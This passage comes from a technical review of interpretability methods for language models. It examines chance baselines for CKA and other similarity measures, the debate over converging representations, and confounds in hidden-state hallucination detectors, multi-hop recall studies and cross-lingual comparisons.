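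Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B. In the layers after the massive activation appears, they blanked out part of the first token's vector before it entered attention, then averaged the model's scores over five benchmarks.

| Share of coordinates blanked out | Without retraining | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.43 | – |
| 10% | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 100% | 37.89 | 62.24 |

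Blanking out 10% of the coordinates, chosen by the size of their normalisation weights, did not hurt performance and may have improved it slightly. Blanking out every coordinate severely damaged performance until the model adapted through fine-tuning. This removes the whole vector, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the massive activation. But blanking out the coordinates with the largest activations also degraded performance substantially.

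Vemula argues for the stronger claim that models need these extremes by design. To test whether the extremes arise only because a standard model's single residual stream must both serve as working memory and hold the answer, Vemula trained small models, with 160 and 290 million parameters, that had a separate protected stream for the answer. An outlier concentrated on the first token reappeared in the protected stream. At the larger size, it was smaller than in a standard model (7.0 times the median coordinate, compared with 28.3) but more concentrated on the first token. A penalty meant to discourage the outlier made it more concentrated.

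This shows that the pattern returns easily, but not that models need it. Vemula's comparison included a model with normalised queries and keys, in which first-token concentration was 0.13, compared with 1.01 in the standard model. That model predicted text about as well without the feature, since all the models of that size had perplexities between 55.4 and 57.7.

However, massive activations may have benefits that language-modelling loss does not capture. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that massive activations grow during pretraining closely in line with a model's resistance to small, deliberate disturbances of its token vectors. Their geometric explanation is that the large values push hidden states away from boundaries where the network's behaviour changes abruptly. The evidence shows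 an association, supported by a theoretical account. Sun and colleagues compared perplexity and did not test whether their modified models were less robust.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a model designed differently can apparently do without massive activations, while a trained model may have come to rely on them. Mao and colleagues showed one way this reliance works in Llama-3.2-1B. When they pushed the trigger coordinate far enough below zero, the massive activation disappeared, and the first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 89% to about 46%, so more attention went to other tokens.

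The first token's extreme values can be essential to the computation and still carry almost no information about the text, because they are nearly the same for every text. In a study of which capital a model has recalled, they can't distinguish France from Japan, so leaving them out of the score loses nothing relevant. Zeroing them inside the running model, however, can disrupt the computation, so a wrong answer afterwards would not show that the first token had stored the capital.

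## How high would the score be by chance?

Two matrices of independent random numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns, have a linear CKA of about 0.80. To interpret a similarity score, we therefore need a null baseline, which is the score to expect from unrelated representations. Without one, someone who found a score of 0.80 between two language models could wrongly conclude that the models treat the inputs in much the same way.

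### Why unrelated representations can score high

CKA compares two tables of dot products between inputs. If the 4,096 coordinates are independent and have a variance of 1, an input's dot product with itself is about 4,096, while its dot product with another input is typically about 64, positive or negative. Each table therefore has large numbers on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so the diagonals agree even if the representations are unrelated.

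With $n$ inputs and $d$ coordinates, the diagonal adds about $nd^2$ to a table's sum of squares and the other entries add about $n^2d$. Only the diagonals match, so CKA is roughly their share of the total:

$$\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a slightly more exact formula that also covers matrices of different widths. With 10,000 inputs instead of 1,000, the chance score falls from 0.80 to 0.29. For the hundred capital-city prompts in Gemma-3-4B, whose vectors have 2,560 coordinates, the chance score would be 0.96. Adding more capitals would hardly lower it, since there are only about 200 countries.

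Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the inflation also affects representations that are related. If the true CKA, with unlimited inputs, is 0.25, the measured value with 1,000 inputs and 4,096 coordinates would be about 0.85, barely above the 0.80 for unrelated data.

Other measures have different chance levels. Gröger and colleagues show that the version of mutual nearest neighbours that divides the number of shared neighbours by $k$ has a chance level of $k/(n-1)$ for $n$ inputs, at any width. With $k=10$ and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.01. In their simulations, RSA's chance score also stayed near zero, while PWCCA's approached its maximum once there were about as many coordinates as inputs.

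Real hidden states usually have a lower chance CKA than $d/(n+d)$, because their variance lies mostly in a few directions. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, note that the variances in brain recordings tend to fall off as a power law, and language models often have outlier dimensions as well. The effective dimension, or participation ratio, summarises how evenly the variance is spread:

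$$r=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If all 4,096 directions have equal variance, $r$ is 4,096, but if $\lambda_i$ is proportional to $1/i$, $r$ is only 48.

Suppose we shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that its vectors no longer belong to the same inputs as those in the other. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the average CKA over all possible shuffles is exactly

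$$\frac{\sqrt{r_X\,r_Y}}{n-1}$$

where $r_X$ and $r_Y$ come from the $n$ inputs in the study. For Gaussian data whose effective dimension is $r$ in the whole population, this works out at about $r/(n+r)$, which is the earlier formula with $r$ in place of $d$.

| Inputs | Chance CKA, equal variances | Chance CKA, variances falling as $1/i$ | Chance neighbour overlap, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
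| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Even when the chance level is low, a high CKA score can reflect only a small part of the hidden states. If one outlier dimension holds nearly all the variance in both matrices, the chance CKA for 1,000 inputs is about 0.001, but a high score would reflect little besides that dimension.

The effective dimension also differs between layers of the same model. A massive activation may concentrate a layer's variance in one direction, which would sharply lower the chance level. CKA against a fixed reference could therefore rise or fall with depth partly because the chance level changes.

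### Removing the bias from the formula

The inflation comes from the diagonals, so the usual correction, debiased CKA, sets both to zero and adjusts the centring. Kornblith and colleagues added it in an updated version of their paper. The debiased score averages zero over all shuffles, and Shi, Han and colleagues give its typical deviation from zero as about $1.4/n$ for $n$ prompts, regardless of width. With a hundred prompts that is 0.014, so even small studies can use it.

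Murphy and colleagues tested the correction by comparing two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. They ran each comparison with the brain data in the correct order, in shuffled order, and replaced by random numbers. Shuffling pairs the network's response to one picture with the brain's response to another, so any remaining score cannot reflect a shared response to particular pictures.

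In the functional MRI data, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct order than for the shuffled one, in every brain region and network layer examined. Debiased CKA fell to zero for both shuffled and random data. For the correct order it was small but positive, and its scores matched a pattern known from earlier work: early visual areas resemble early network layers, and later areas resemble later ones. For magnetic recordings of brain activity, debiased CKA showed no agreement, while ordinary CKA gave the same positive scores with and without shuffling.

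Even debiased CKA is slightly biased, because CKA is a ratio and dividing one unbiased estimate by another generally introduces bias. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that CKA has no unbiased estimator, meaning one whose average over many samples equals the true value. The same is true of the squared Procrustes distance.

A related distance does have an unbiased estimator, because it adds and subtracts the same quantities instead of dividing them:

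$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\langle K,K\rangle+\langle H,H\rangle-2\langle K,H\rangle$$

$K$ and $H$ are the centred tables of dot products for the whole population of inputs, and $\langle K,H\rangle$ is the average product of their matching entries. Xiong and colleagues also show that the error of the estimate shrinks as the numbers of inputs and coordinates grow, at a rate that does not depend on how complex the inputs are. However, the centred kernel distance changes with the overall scale of the vectors and has no fixed maximum. It is zero only when the two tables are identical. For unrelated representations, only the last term is zero, so the chance value is the sum of the first two terms and differs from study to study.

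Sampling too few coordinates lowers the similarity score, the opposite of the effect of sampling too few inputs. Kang and colleagues found that recording only some of a brain region's neurons lowers CKA and CCA, because the main directions in the sample don't line up with those of the full population. This matters less for open language models, because researchers can read every coordinate.

### Estimating the baseline by shuffling

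Debiasing formulas exist for only a few measures. Gröger and colleagues offer a procedure that works for any of them, because it measures the baseline on the study's own data:

1. Compute the score with the rows correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that the vector for France might sit opposite the vector for Japan, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle at least 200 times.
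4. Sort the shuffled scores together with the real one and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
5. Set the calibrated score to zero if the real score is at or below $\tau$. Otherwise rescale it so that $\tau$ becomes 0 and the measure's maximum stays where it was:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau}$$

The procedure also gives a p-value, which is the share of the 201 scores at least as high as the real one, counting the real one. In the earlier example with a true CKA of 0.25, the raw score was 0.85 and the threshold would be just above 0.80. The calibrated score would then be about 0.25, close to the true value.

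The guarantee against false positives requires the rows to be interchangeable. Ten phrasings of the France question and ten of the Japan question violate this requirement, because rows from the same country are related. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles here, such as moving each country's ten rows as a block. A researcher who writes ten phrasings of the question for each of 200 countries has 2,000 prompts but far fewer independent inputs.

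### Picking the best of many layers

Researchers who compare two models often don't know which layers correspond, so they score every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs, and two 80-layer models have 6,400. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 1,024 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 6,400 about 3.7. Neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so the real effect is smaller, but deeper models still have more pairs that could score high by chance.

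Gröger and colleagues demonstrated the effect with artificial models made of random numbers, where the highest CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not solve the problem. The shuffled data must go through the same selection as the real data, so they apply one shuffle to all the layers of a model, find the best pair again, and build the baseline from those maxima.

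The same issue arises whenever a paper reports the layer where a score peaks. Noise alone tends to produce a higher peak across 80 layers than across 12.

### Do models converge as they grow?

In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if one learns from text and another from images. In their data, the more capable language models had representations more similar to those of image models. But these language models also tend to have wider vectors and more layers, and both can raise the chance score.

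Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with their calibration, using 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions and 204 pairs of a language model and an image model. For each pair, they used the best-matching layers. The table gives the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of models.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
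|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, so the models share some global structure. The evidence that more capable models share more global structure largely disappeared, but neighbour overlap still rose with capability. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker Aristotelian hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are close to which. A version of CKA that depends on exact distances between close inputs showed no agreement beyond chance for most pairs, so the models seem to share neighbours but not the distances between them.

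Later papers dispute both halves of this result. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the contrast between local and global is misleading, because neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are linked, while CKA also depends on distances. They compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. After calibration, agreement on these trees also grew with model ability, but it weakened when the lengths of the links had to match too. However, Shi, Han and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree result mostly repeats the neighbour result.

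Shi, Han and colleagues also show that calibrating a maximum over layer pairs can remove a trend. The threshold depends on the pair with the highest chance level, which need not be the pair with the best real match. If effective dimension grows quickly with model size, calibration subtracts more from larger models. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the rank correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though with only three model sizes. In the Pythia family, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold, the correlation only fell from 0.93 to 0.89. With fixed layers instead of the maximum, either at mid depth or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families.

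They also found that calibration changed the trend in debiased CKA by at most 0.06 within any family, which is hard to reconcile with the drop from 0.65 to −0.01 in the table. The difference may arise because Gröger and colleagues pooled several families. How the data were prepared mattered even more. The original Platonic study clipped extreme values before scaling each vector to the same length. Without the clipping, the trend for the BLOOMZ models at mid depth fell from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. A few extreme coordinates may therefore determine whether models appear to converge.

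The surviving local agreement is also less local than it sounds, because the ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 inputs are the closest 1% and may not be very similar to the input. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection searched for neighbours to 15 million items. The overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance, while pairs of models of the same kind kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap between image and language models stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that such models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Shi, Han and colleagues agree that a fixed $k$ tests finer detail in a larger set, and attribute at least part of the drop to that.

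Noise in the inputs can also lower a score. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) separates linear CKA into agreement about the underlying scene and a reliability factor for each kind of input. Captions of the same picture mention different details, so a model that responds strongly to those differences can score lower than another model that represents the scene equally well.

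Whether global similarity grows with scale is therefore an open question, but above-chance similarity of some kind is well established. Neither growth with scale nor above-chance similarity would show much about which particular facts a model knows. Two models could both place capital-city prompts together, far from recipes and football reports, and share many neighbours for that reason alone. Their overlap would be far above chance even if one of them knew none of the capitals.

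### Choosing a control

A shuffle test rules out agreement that comes only from the width of the vectors, the number of inputs and the spread of variance, but passing it does not show that the models learned anything. Two untrained networks can pass if both give similar vectors to prompts that share most of their words. Gröger and colleagues did find calibrated scores of zero for unrelated random networks that received the same inputs, but those inputs were Gaussian noise, which has little structure for the networks to preserve.

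Shuffling doesn't detect dominant inputs either. An input with an enormous vector in both models can bring their CKA close to 1. Nearly every shuffle pairs that vector with an ordinary one, so the baseline is low and the score easily exceeds it.

Running an untrained copy of the network on the same texts shows how much similarity comes from the architecture and the inputs. In Cárdenas Piepereit's comparison of Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5, for example, the neighbour overlap of the untrained copies is a more informative baseline for the trained models than zero. But an untrained network usually lacks the outlier dimensions and massive activations that training produces, so a difference between it and the trained network needn't reflect knowledge.

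For row-by-row cosine, the natural baseline is the average for random pairs, as it was for anisotropy. When comparing English prompts with their Spanish versions, we can shuffle the Spanish rows to pair each English prompt with an unrelated Spanish sentence at the same layer.

Random pairs still differ from true pairs in many ways besides meaning. A long English sentence usually has a long translation, and averaged vectors can carry information about length, so true pairs could score higher than random ones through length alone. Word frequency causes a similar problem, since the name of a large country is common in both languages and the name of a small one is rare in both. Drawing the random pairs, or restricting the shuffles, within groups of similar length and frequency controls for both. A score above that baseline could still come from other properties, such as the topic or the sentence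 structure.

A shuffle test is almost useless for comparing two layers of one model. Layers 19 and 20 receive the same text and share a residual stream, so their correctly paired states will be more similar than shuffled ones even if layer 20 does nothing. More useful baselines are the similarity that addition alone would produce and the similarity between the same layers of an untrained copy. Neither baseline links a change to a particular fact. To link layer 20 to the recall of capitals, a researcher would also need to test prompts that match in length and word frequency but don't ask for a capital, such as "The people of France are", and find that the change at layer 20 is different for the capital prompts.

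## How is change from layer to layer read as the formation of knowledge?

A model's hidden states often change differently from layer to layer when it answers a question correctly than when it answers wrongly. Some researchers use this difference only to estimate whether an answer is right without looking it up. Others conclude from it that the model recalled or worked out the answer at a certain layer, but the difference can predict correctness well without explaining where the knowledge came from.

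Suppose a model names the capitals of 50 large countries and 50 small ones, and gets 45 and 25 of them right. Its hidden states settle early for every large country, because their capitals' names are common words, and late for every small one. Researchers usually grade a predictor by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Early settling would have an AUROC of 0.74, which is about what real detectors achieve. Yet within either group of countries it would be 0.5, because the depth at which the states settle would depend only on how common the word is, not on whether the model knows that particular capital.

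### Early convergence as certainty

Bu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, compare each hidden state of a token with the same token's final one:

$$s_l=\cos(h_l,h_L)$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers. When a model was confident, they observed, $s_l$ was steady in the early layers and then rose quickly. For uncertain answers it fluctuated and rose slowly. To score a token, they search from layer 10 onward for the layer $\tau$ where the curve bends most sharply. They then compute one score for the layers up to the bend and another for the layers after it:

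$$\text{stability}=1-\mathrm{Var}(s_1,\dots,s_\tau),\qquad \text{convergence}=\frac{1}{L-\tau}\sum_{l=\tau+1}^{L}(s_l-s_{l-1})$$

The token's score is the mean of the two. The answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, each weighted by how much attention the token gets from a chosen head in the last layer.

This works fairly well as a predictor, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.84 on four question-answering datasets and six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It beat every rival method in all 24 combinations of dataset and model, including semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. It also needs only one answer per question, which cut the computing time for a 7-billion-parameter model from about 25 hours to one.

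The explanation is on weaker ground. In the convergence score, all the intermediate terms cancel, and since $s_L=1$ the score is simply

$$\frac{1-s_\tau}{L-\tau}$$

In a 32-layer model with the bend at layer 16, a state that is already close to its final direction ($s_\tau=0.9$) scores 0.006, and one that is still far away ($s_\tau=0.2$) scores 0.05. A high score therefore means that the state's direction changes a lot after the bend. This fits poorly with the observation that started the project, that familiar words and names show up in the early layers.

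The two scores also do poorly on their own, as these examples show.

| Model and dataset | Combined | Stability alone | Convergence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, CoQA | 0.767 | 0.511 | 0.474 |
| Qwen 7B, SQuAD | 0.719 | 0.410 | 0.498 |
| Llama 8B, CoQA | 0.732 | 0.525 | 0.526 |
| Llama 8B, Natural Questions | 0.837 | 0.708 | 0.574 |
| Llama 3B, Natural Questions | 0.769 | 0.625 | 0.678 |

Stability alone scored below 0.5 in ten of the 24 combinations, so in those cases the steadier answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. Two scores near chance can still predict well together if their errors cancel, perhaps because both depend on where the bend falls. But if certainty took the form of early stability followed by decisive convergence, we would expect each score to predict correctness at least modestly on its own.

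Residual accumulation is one rival explanation. In the idealised sum of unrelated updates, similarity to the final layer rises as $\sqrt{l/L}$. With a bend at layer 16 of 32, this curve gives a stability of 0.98 and a convergence of 0.018, even though no decision occurs at any layer. Bu and colleagues don't compare their curves with such a baseline.

Word frequency is another possible explanation. The paper's example traces a sentence about Puerto Rico joining the United States through the layers, and the logit lens shows "Rico" after "Puerto" almost from the first layers. A model can complete that phrase without any knowledge of history. A fair test would compare right and wrong answers made of equally common words, but the main results include no such comparison.

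The paper compares its score with semantic entropy, a measure of output confidence, and finds a correlation of only 0.01 to 0.14, so the score isn't just a way to approximate sampling several answers with less compute. The paper does not test whether the score still predicts correctness among answers to which the model gave the same probability.

Bu and colleagues also found that the similarity between neighbouring layers often falls in the last few layers, and suggested that the model is concentrating on the dimensions it needs for the next word. *CrossHallu* interpreted such drops as a possible sign of hallucination, and we can't decide between the two interpretations from the geometry alone.

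### The direction of updates as a sign of hallucination

*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines each layer's updates to the hidden state instead of the states themselves. It starts from the common view that, within a layer, attention moves information already in the text and the feed-forward part adds knowledge stored in the weights. If so, the balance between the two might differ when a model makes something up.

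Their ICR score is meant to measure that balance. Take the update $\Delta h$ at the token "is" in "The capital of France is". For every token $j$ in the text, they calculate how far the update points along that token's hidden state:

$$p_j=\frac{\Delta h\cdot h_j}{\|h_j\|}$$

A softmax function turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues do the same with the attention from "is" to each token, and compare the two sets of shares over the 20 tokens with the most attention. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two sets are identical and approaches 1 if they hardly overlap. If "is" attends mostly to "France" and the update points mostly toward the vector at "France", the score is low, and they infer that attention drove the update. If the score is high, they infer that the feed-forward part drove it.

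In Qwen2.5-7B, the score was low in layers 0 to 3, peaked around layers 10 to 15 and declined after layer 21, with nearly the same curve on four datasets. The score at layer 11, the best single layer, separated hallucinated from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.769 on HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark. A small network trained on the scores from all layers, averaged over the answer's tokens, reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.84 across three models and four datasets.

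The ICR score does not always show whether an update came from attention or the feed-forward part of the layer. Attention multiplies other tokens' hidden states by weight matrices before adding them to the stream, so an update that comes entirely from attention can point in a quite different direction from the hidden state it draws on. For example, an attention head that turned "France" into "Paris" would produce a high ICR score, and Zhang and colleagues would attribute the update to the feed-forward part.

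The paper's ablation on Gemma-2 also suggests that the comparison with attention matters less than the theory implies. The ablation replaced the attention shares with equal shares for every token and trained the network again.

| Dataset | Full score | Equal shares in place of attention |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.844 | 0.799 |
| SQuAD | 0.814 | 0.777 |
| HotpotQA | 0.841 | 0.783 |
| TriviaQA | 0.800 | 0.772 |

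With equal shares, the score no longer reflects attention and measures only how unevenly the update projects onto the tokens, yet it keeps between 83% and 91% of its advantage over guessing. This unevenness depends partly on the update's length. If the projections onto two tokens are 1 and 2, softmax gives 0.27 and 0.73. An update five times as long in the same direction gives 0.007 and 0.993. Some of what the network detects may therefore be the update's length, whichever part of the layer the update comes from.

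Results on new datasets support the same conclusion. For Llama-3, a network trained on one of HaluEval, SQuAD and HotpotQA scored 0.72 to 0.78 on the other two, which fits the paper's claim that the pattern belongs to the model more than to the dataset. On TriviaQA, the same networks scored only 0.57 to 0.63, compared with 0.73 for a network trained on TriviaQA. A general signature of recall should have carried over to TriviaQA in particular, because its questions come without a passage and the model has to answer from memory.

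Zhang and colleagues compared their network with output confidence as a baseline. On TriviaQA with Gemma-2, the perplexity of the answer had an AUROC of 0.777, close to their network's 0.800, though the gap was wider on most other datasets. They did not combine the two measures or hold confidence fixed.

Word frequency clearly has some effect. In one wrong answer, "The Vietnam War draft", the network gave "Vietnam" a 0.19 probability of being correct but gave "The" 0.98. In the correct answer "The Cree", "Cree" got 0.55 and a blank space at the end got 0.06. Zhang and colleagues conclude that common tokens act as noise. Because they average over all tokens, an answer's score depends on how many function words and punctuation marks it contains. They ran no interventions and leave those to future work.

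### Answer length

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives reason to doubt many hallucination detectors, including good ones. It finds that they look better than they are when researchers grade answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, and that answer length alone can detect hallucinations as well as complex methods do.

If a question asks for the capital of France and the reference answer is "Paris", the answer "Paris" overlaps completely, while "It is Paris, which lies on the Seine in the north of the country" shares only one word with the reference. Measures that penalise extra words can mark the longer answer wrong. Any score that correlates with answer length then appears to detect errors.

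Bu and colleagues judged correctness by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, along with exact match and BERTScore, which compares word vectors, and they report that their advantage holds under all three. But exact match penalizes extra words even more than ROUGE-L does, so this agreement doesn't rule out answer length as the explanation for the advantage.

The token weighting could also make the score depend on answer length. It uses raw attention values, which in a causal model normally add up to 1 over the question and answer together. A longer answer can therefore collect a larger total weight and a higher score, whatever its trajectories look like. A plain average over tokens would not have this problem, and using one lowered the AUROC in every case, from 0.837 to 0.685 for Llama 8B on Natural Questions. The attention weights may help by picking out the important words, as the paper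 argues, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of length.

*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) directly checks whether output length explains its detector's performance. It sorts outputs into four equal groups by length and tests the detector, the Latent Critic, within each group. AUROC stayed between 0.955 and 0.980. In the longest tenth of outputs it was 0.865, but with only 31 examples and a wide margin of error. If the detector had relied mainly on length, AUROC within each group should have dropped sharply. This test is easy to run and would strengthen both of the trajectory methods above. It would not rule out word frequency as an explanation, because short answers can be common or rare words.

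### The distance between a right and a wrong answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, create two versions of a question, one with the correct answer appended and one with a wrong answer, and compare the hidden states at the last token of each. Like Ethayarajh, they subtract the average cosine of random pairs, which they take from the same benchmark.

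A low similarity means that the model represents the right and wrong versions very differently. The similarity was computed at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, on two benchmarks that mostly require recalling facts (BioMixQA on biomedicine and SciQ on school science) and two that mostly require reasoning (LogiQA and MathQA). It was generally lower for the factual benchmarks.

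Wang and colleagues suggest that the wording of the answer options may explain why models appear to separate truth from falsehood more clearly when they only need to recall a fact. Wrong options in factual tests often name something entirely different from the right answer, while wrong options in reasoning tests are near misses with similar wording. "Carbon dioxide" and "helium" differ more than "24 km" and "26 km", which even end in the same token. Wang and colleagues do not test this explanation, for example by giving both kinds of question equally similar options.

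The symmetry of the cosine also supports the wording explanation, because swapping the right and wrong answers leaves the score unchanged. A model that answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia could produce the same distance between "Sydney" and "Canberra" as a model that answers correctly. A useful control would be the distance between two wrong answers to the same question. If "Sydney" and "Melbourne" were as far apart as "Sydney" and "Canberra", the distance would not reflect whether an answer is true.

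The four benchmarks differed most in the early layers and became more alike later. Probes that Wang and colleagues trained to pick out the right option, however, improved only in the middle and late layers. If the distance reflected recalled facts, we would expect it to roughly track the probes' improvement. Because the differences between benchmarks were largest in the early layers, they look more like differences between words.

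Another experiment in the same paper shows how much the last token can affect a measurement of hidden states. For 24 benchmarks, Wang and colleagues measured the share of near-zero coordinates in Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state at the end of each question, averaged over layers 0 to 3. The share differed between benchmarks, and correcting for prompt length hardly changed their ranking (a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original). When the researchers added "Answer:" to every prompt so that all of them ended in the same token, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.37. The factual and reasoning benchmarks did not differ significantly with or without the suffix. The researchers therefore dropped any conclusion about knowledge and reasoning from this measure.

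Wang and colleagues did not repeat that control for the distance between answers, whose last tokens are usually different words. They did swap prompt templates, but only for the probes, which kept their advantage on factual questions under both templates. The distance result is therefore an association between a type of benchmark and a geometric score. It doesn't show that the score predicts whether the model will answer correctly, because they compared benchmarks rather than right and wrong responses.

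### A long question and its parts

Completing "The capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower is" requires two facts, or hops. The first leads from the tower to France, which researchers call the bridge entity, and the second from France to Paris. A natural hypothesis is that the model finds France in earlier layers and Paris in later ones.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this with questions of up to four hops on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. As supplementary evidence, they compared each long question, layer by layer, with the single-hop questions it contains. For the example above, these would be "The country that contains the Eiffel Tower is" and "The capital of France is". The comparison used the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward part and the output of attention, at the subject and at the last token. The long question gradually became less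 similar to its early hops and more similar to its later ones with depth. Similarity was also higher when the model answered the long question correctly than when it failed despite knowing each of the facts needed, and this gap grew for later hops. They take the similarity as a sign that the model is recalling the needed fact, and the gap as a sign of insufficient recall.

Shared wording could also produce some of this similarity. In the long question, "The capital of the country" comes before "Tower", just as "The capital of" comes before "France" in "The capital of France is". That alone could make the model's states at "Tower" and "France" similar. A control would compare the long question with one about another country, such as "The capital of Japan is". If the similarity were just as high, it would come from the relation "capital of" and not from the fact about France. Liu and colleagues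 normalise their scores but describe no such control. Comparing correct with incorrect cases helps, because both contain the same kinds of question, though correct cases may involve more famous names.

The main evidence comes from Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a placeholder in a different prompt and has the model describe it. If the description mentions France, the state presumably encoded information about France. The table shows the average earliest layer at which this worked for Llama 3, and how often the final answer appeared before the first bridge entity in questions where both could be decoded.

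| Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token | Answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% of 258 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% of 185 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% of 116 |

In many cases, traces of the answer appeared before traces of the intermediate step that should lead to it, which is evidence against a strict hop-by-hop order. Liu and colleagues propose that models retrieve several possible facts in parallel, partly from the wording of the question, and select among them in deeper layers.

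The researchers recognised that common place names could distort these figures, because Patchscopes produces partly random text from early layers that often mentions well-known countries and cities. The earliest layer is also a minimum over many attempts, so a single chance mention can make it too early. To check, they kept only the tenth of the descriptions most similar to the original question. For four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer still appeared first, but its lead shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 under one version of the filter and 0.8 under another. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity appeared before the answer on average, even without a filter. Counting how often an unrelated city appears equally early would give a cleaner baseline.

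Liu and colleagues also disturbed individual states and measured how much the probability of the right answer dropped. In GPT-J, disturbing the last tokens in early layers had more effect than disturbing the subject. In Llama 3, it had much less effect. Llama 3, which shows the clearer inversion, therefore seems not to depend much on the early traces of its answer, so it is risky to assume that a model recalls a fact at the first layer where the fact becomes readable.

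### Similar translations as shared meaning

Many studies find that a sentence and its translation have the most similar hidden states in the middle layers. Researchers infer that the model converts each language into a shared representation of meaning, processes it in those layers, and returns to the original language near the end. The model would then complete "La capital de Francia es" using the same knowledge it uses for "The capital of France is".

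*LinguaMap* reports very high cosine similarities between the hidden states of translated prompts in Qwen-3-32B. The similarity to English was about 0.99 for Spanish and French in layers 6 to 55, 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi. In Bloom-7.1B, the similarity between English and Arabic fell to 0.36 in the late layers. But these cosines compare averages over all the tokens of a prompt, so without a baseline from unrelated sentences, even 0.99 could reflect little more than one extreme token. The prompts are also multiple-choice questions, so translations share their layout and many of their numbers and names.

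*LinguaMap* tests its account by fine-tuning only the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B. On prompts that mixed English with another language, the share of answers in the intended language rose from 8% to nearly 100%. This is good evidence that changing the late layers is enough to control the output language. The middle layers were frozen, so they produced the same hidden states from the same input after training as before. The similarity measured there was therefore guaranteed to stay the same, though the paper presents this as evidence that the shared meaning survived.

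*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) uses better controls. It takes only the final token of each sentence and compares true translations with unrelated sentence pairs. This removes similarity that every pair gains through anisotropy or shared updates. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse 8B, the gap between true and unrelated pairs was widest in the middle layers. Nearest-neighbour overlap also peaked there, so sentences tended to have the same neighbours in English as in Japanese, Korean, Dutch or Italian. The unrelated pairs were not matched for length or shared names, which could account for some of the gap, especially between languages that use the same alphabet.

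Tezuka and Inoue also looked for the cause. A feed-forward neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. For each language, they chose the 1,000 neurons that moved sentences most strongly toward the shared region, about 0.2% of the total. Switching these off greatly reduced the gap between true and unrelated pairs in sentences not used for the selection. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

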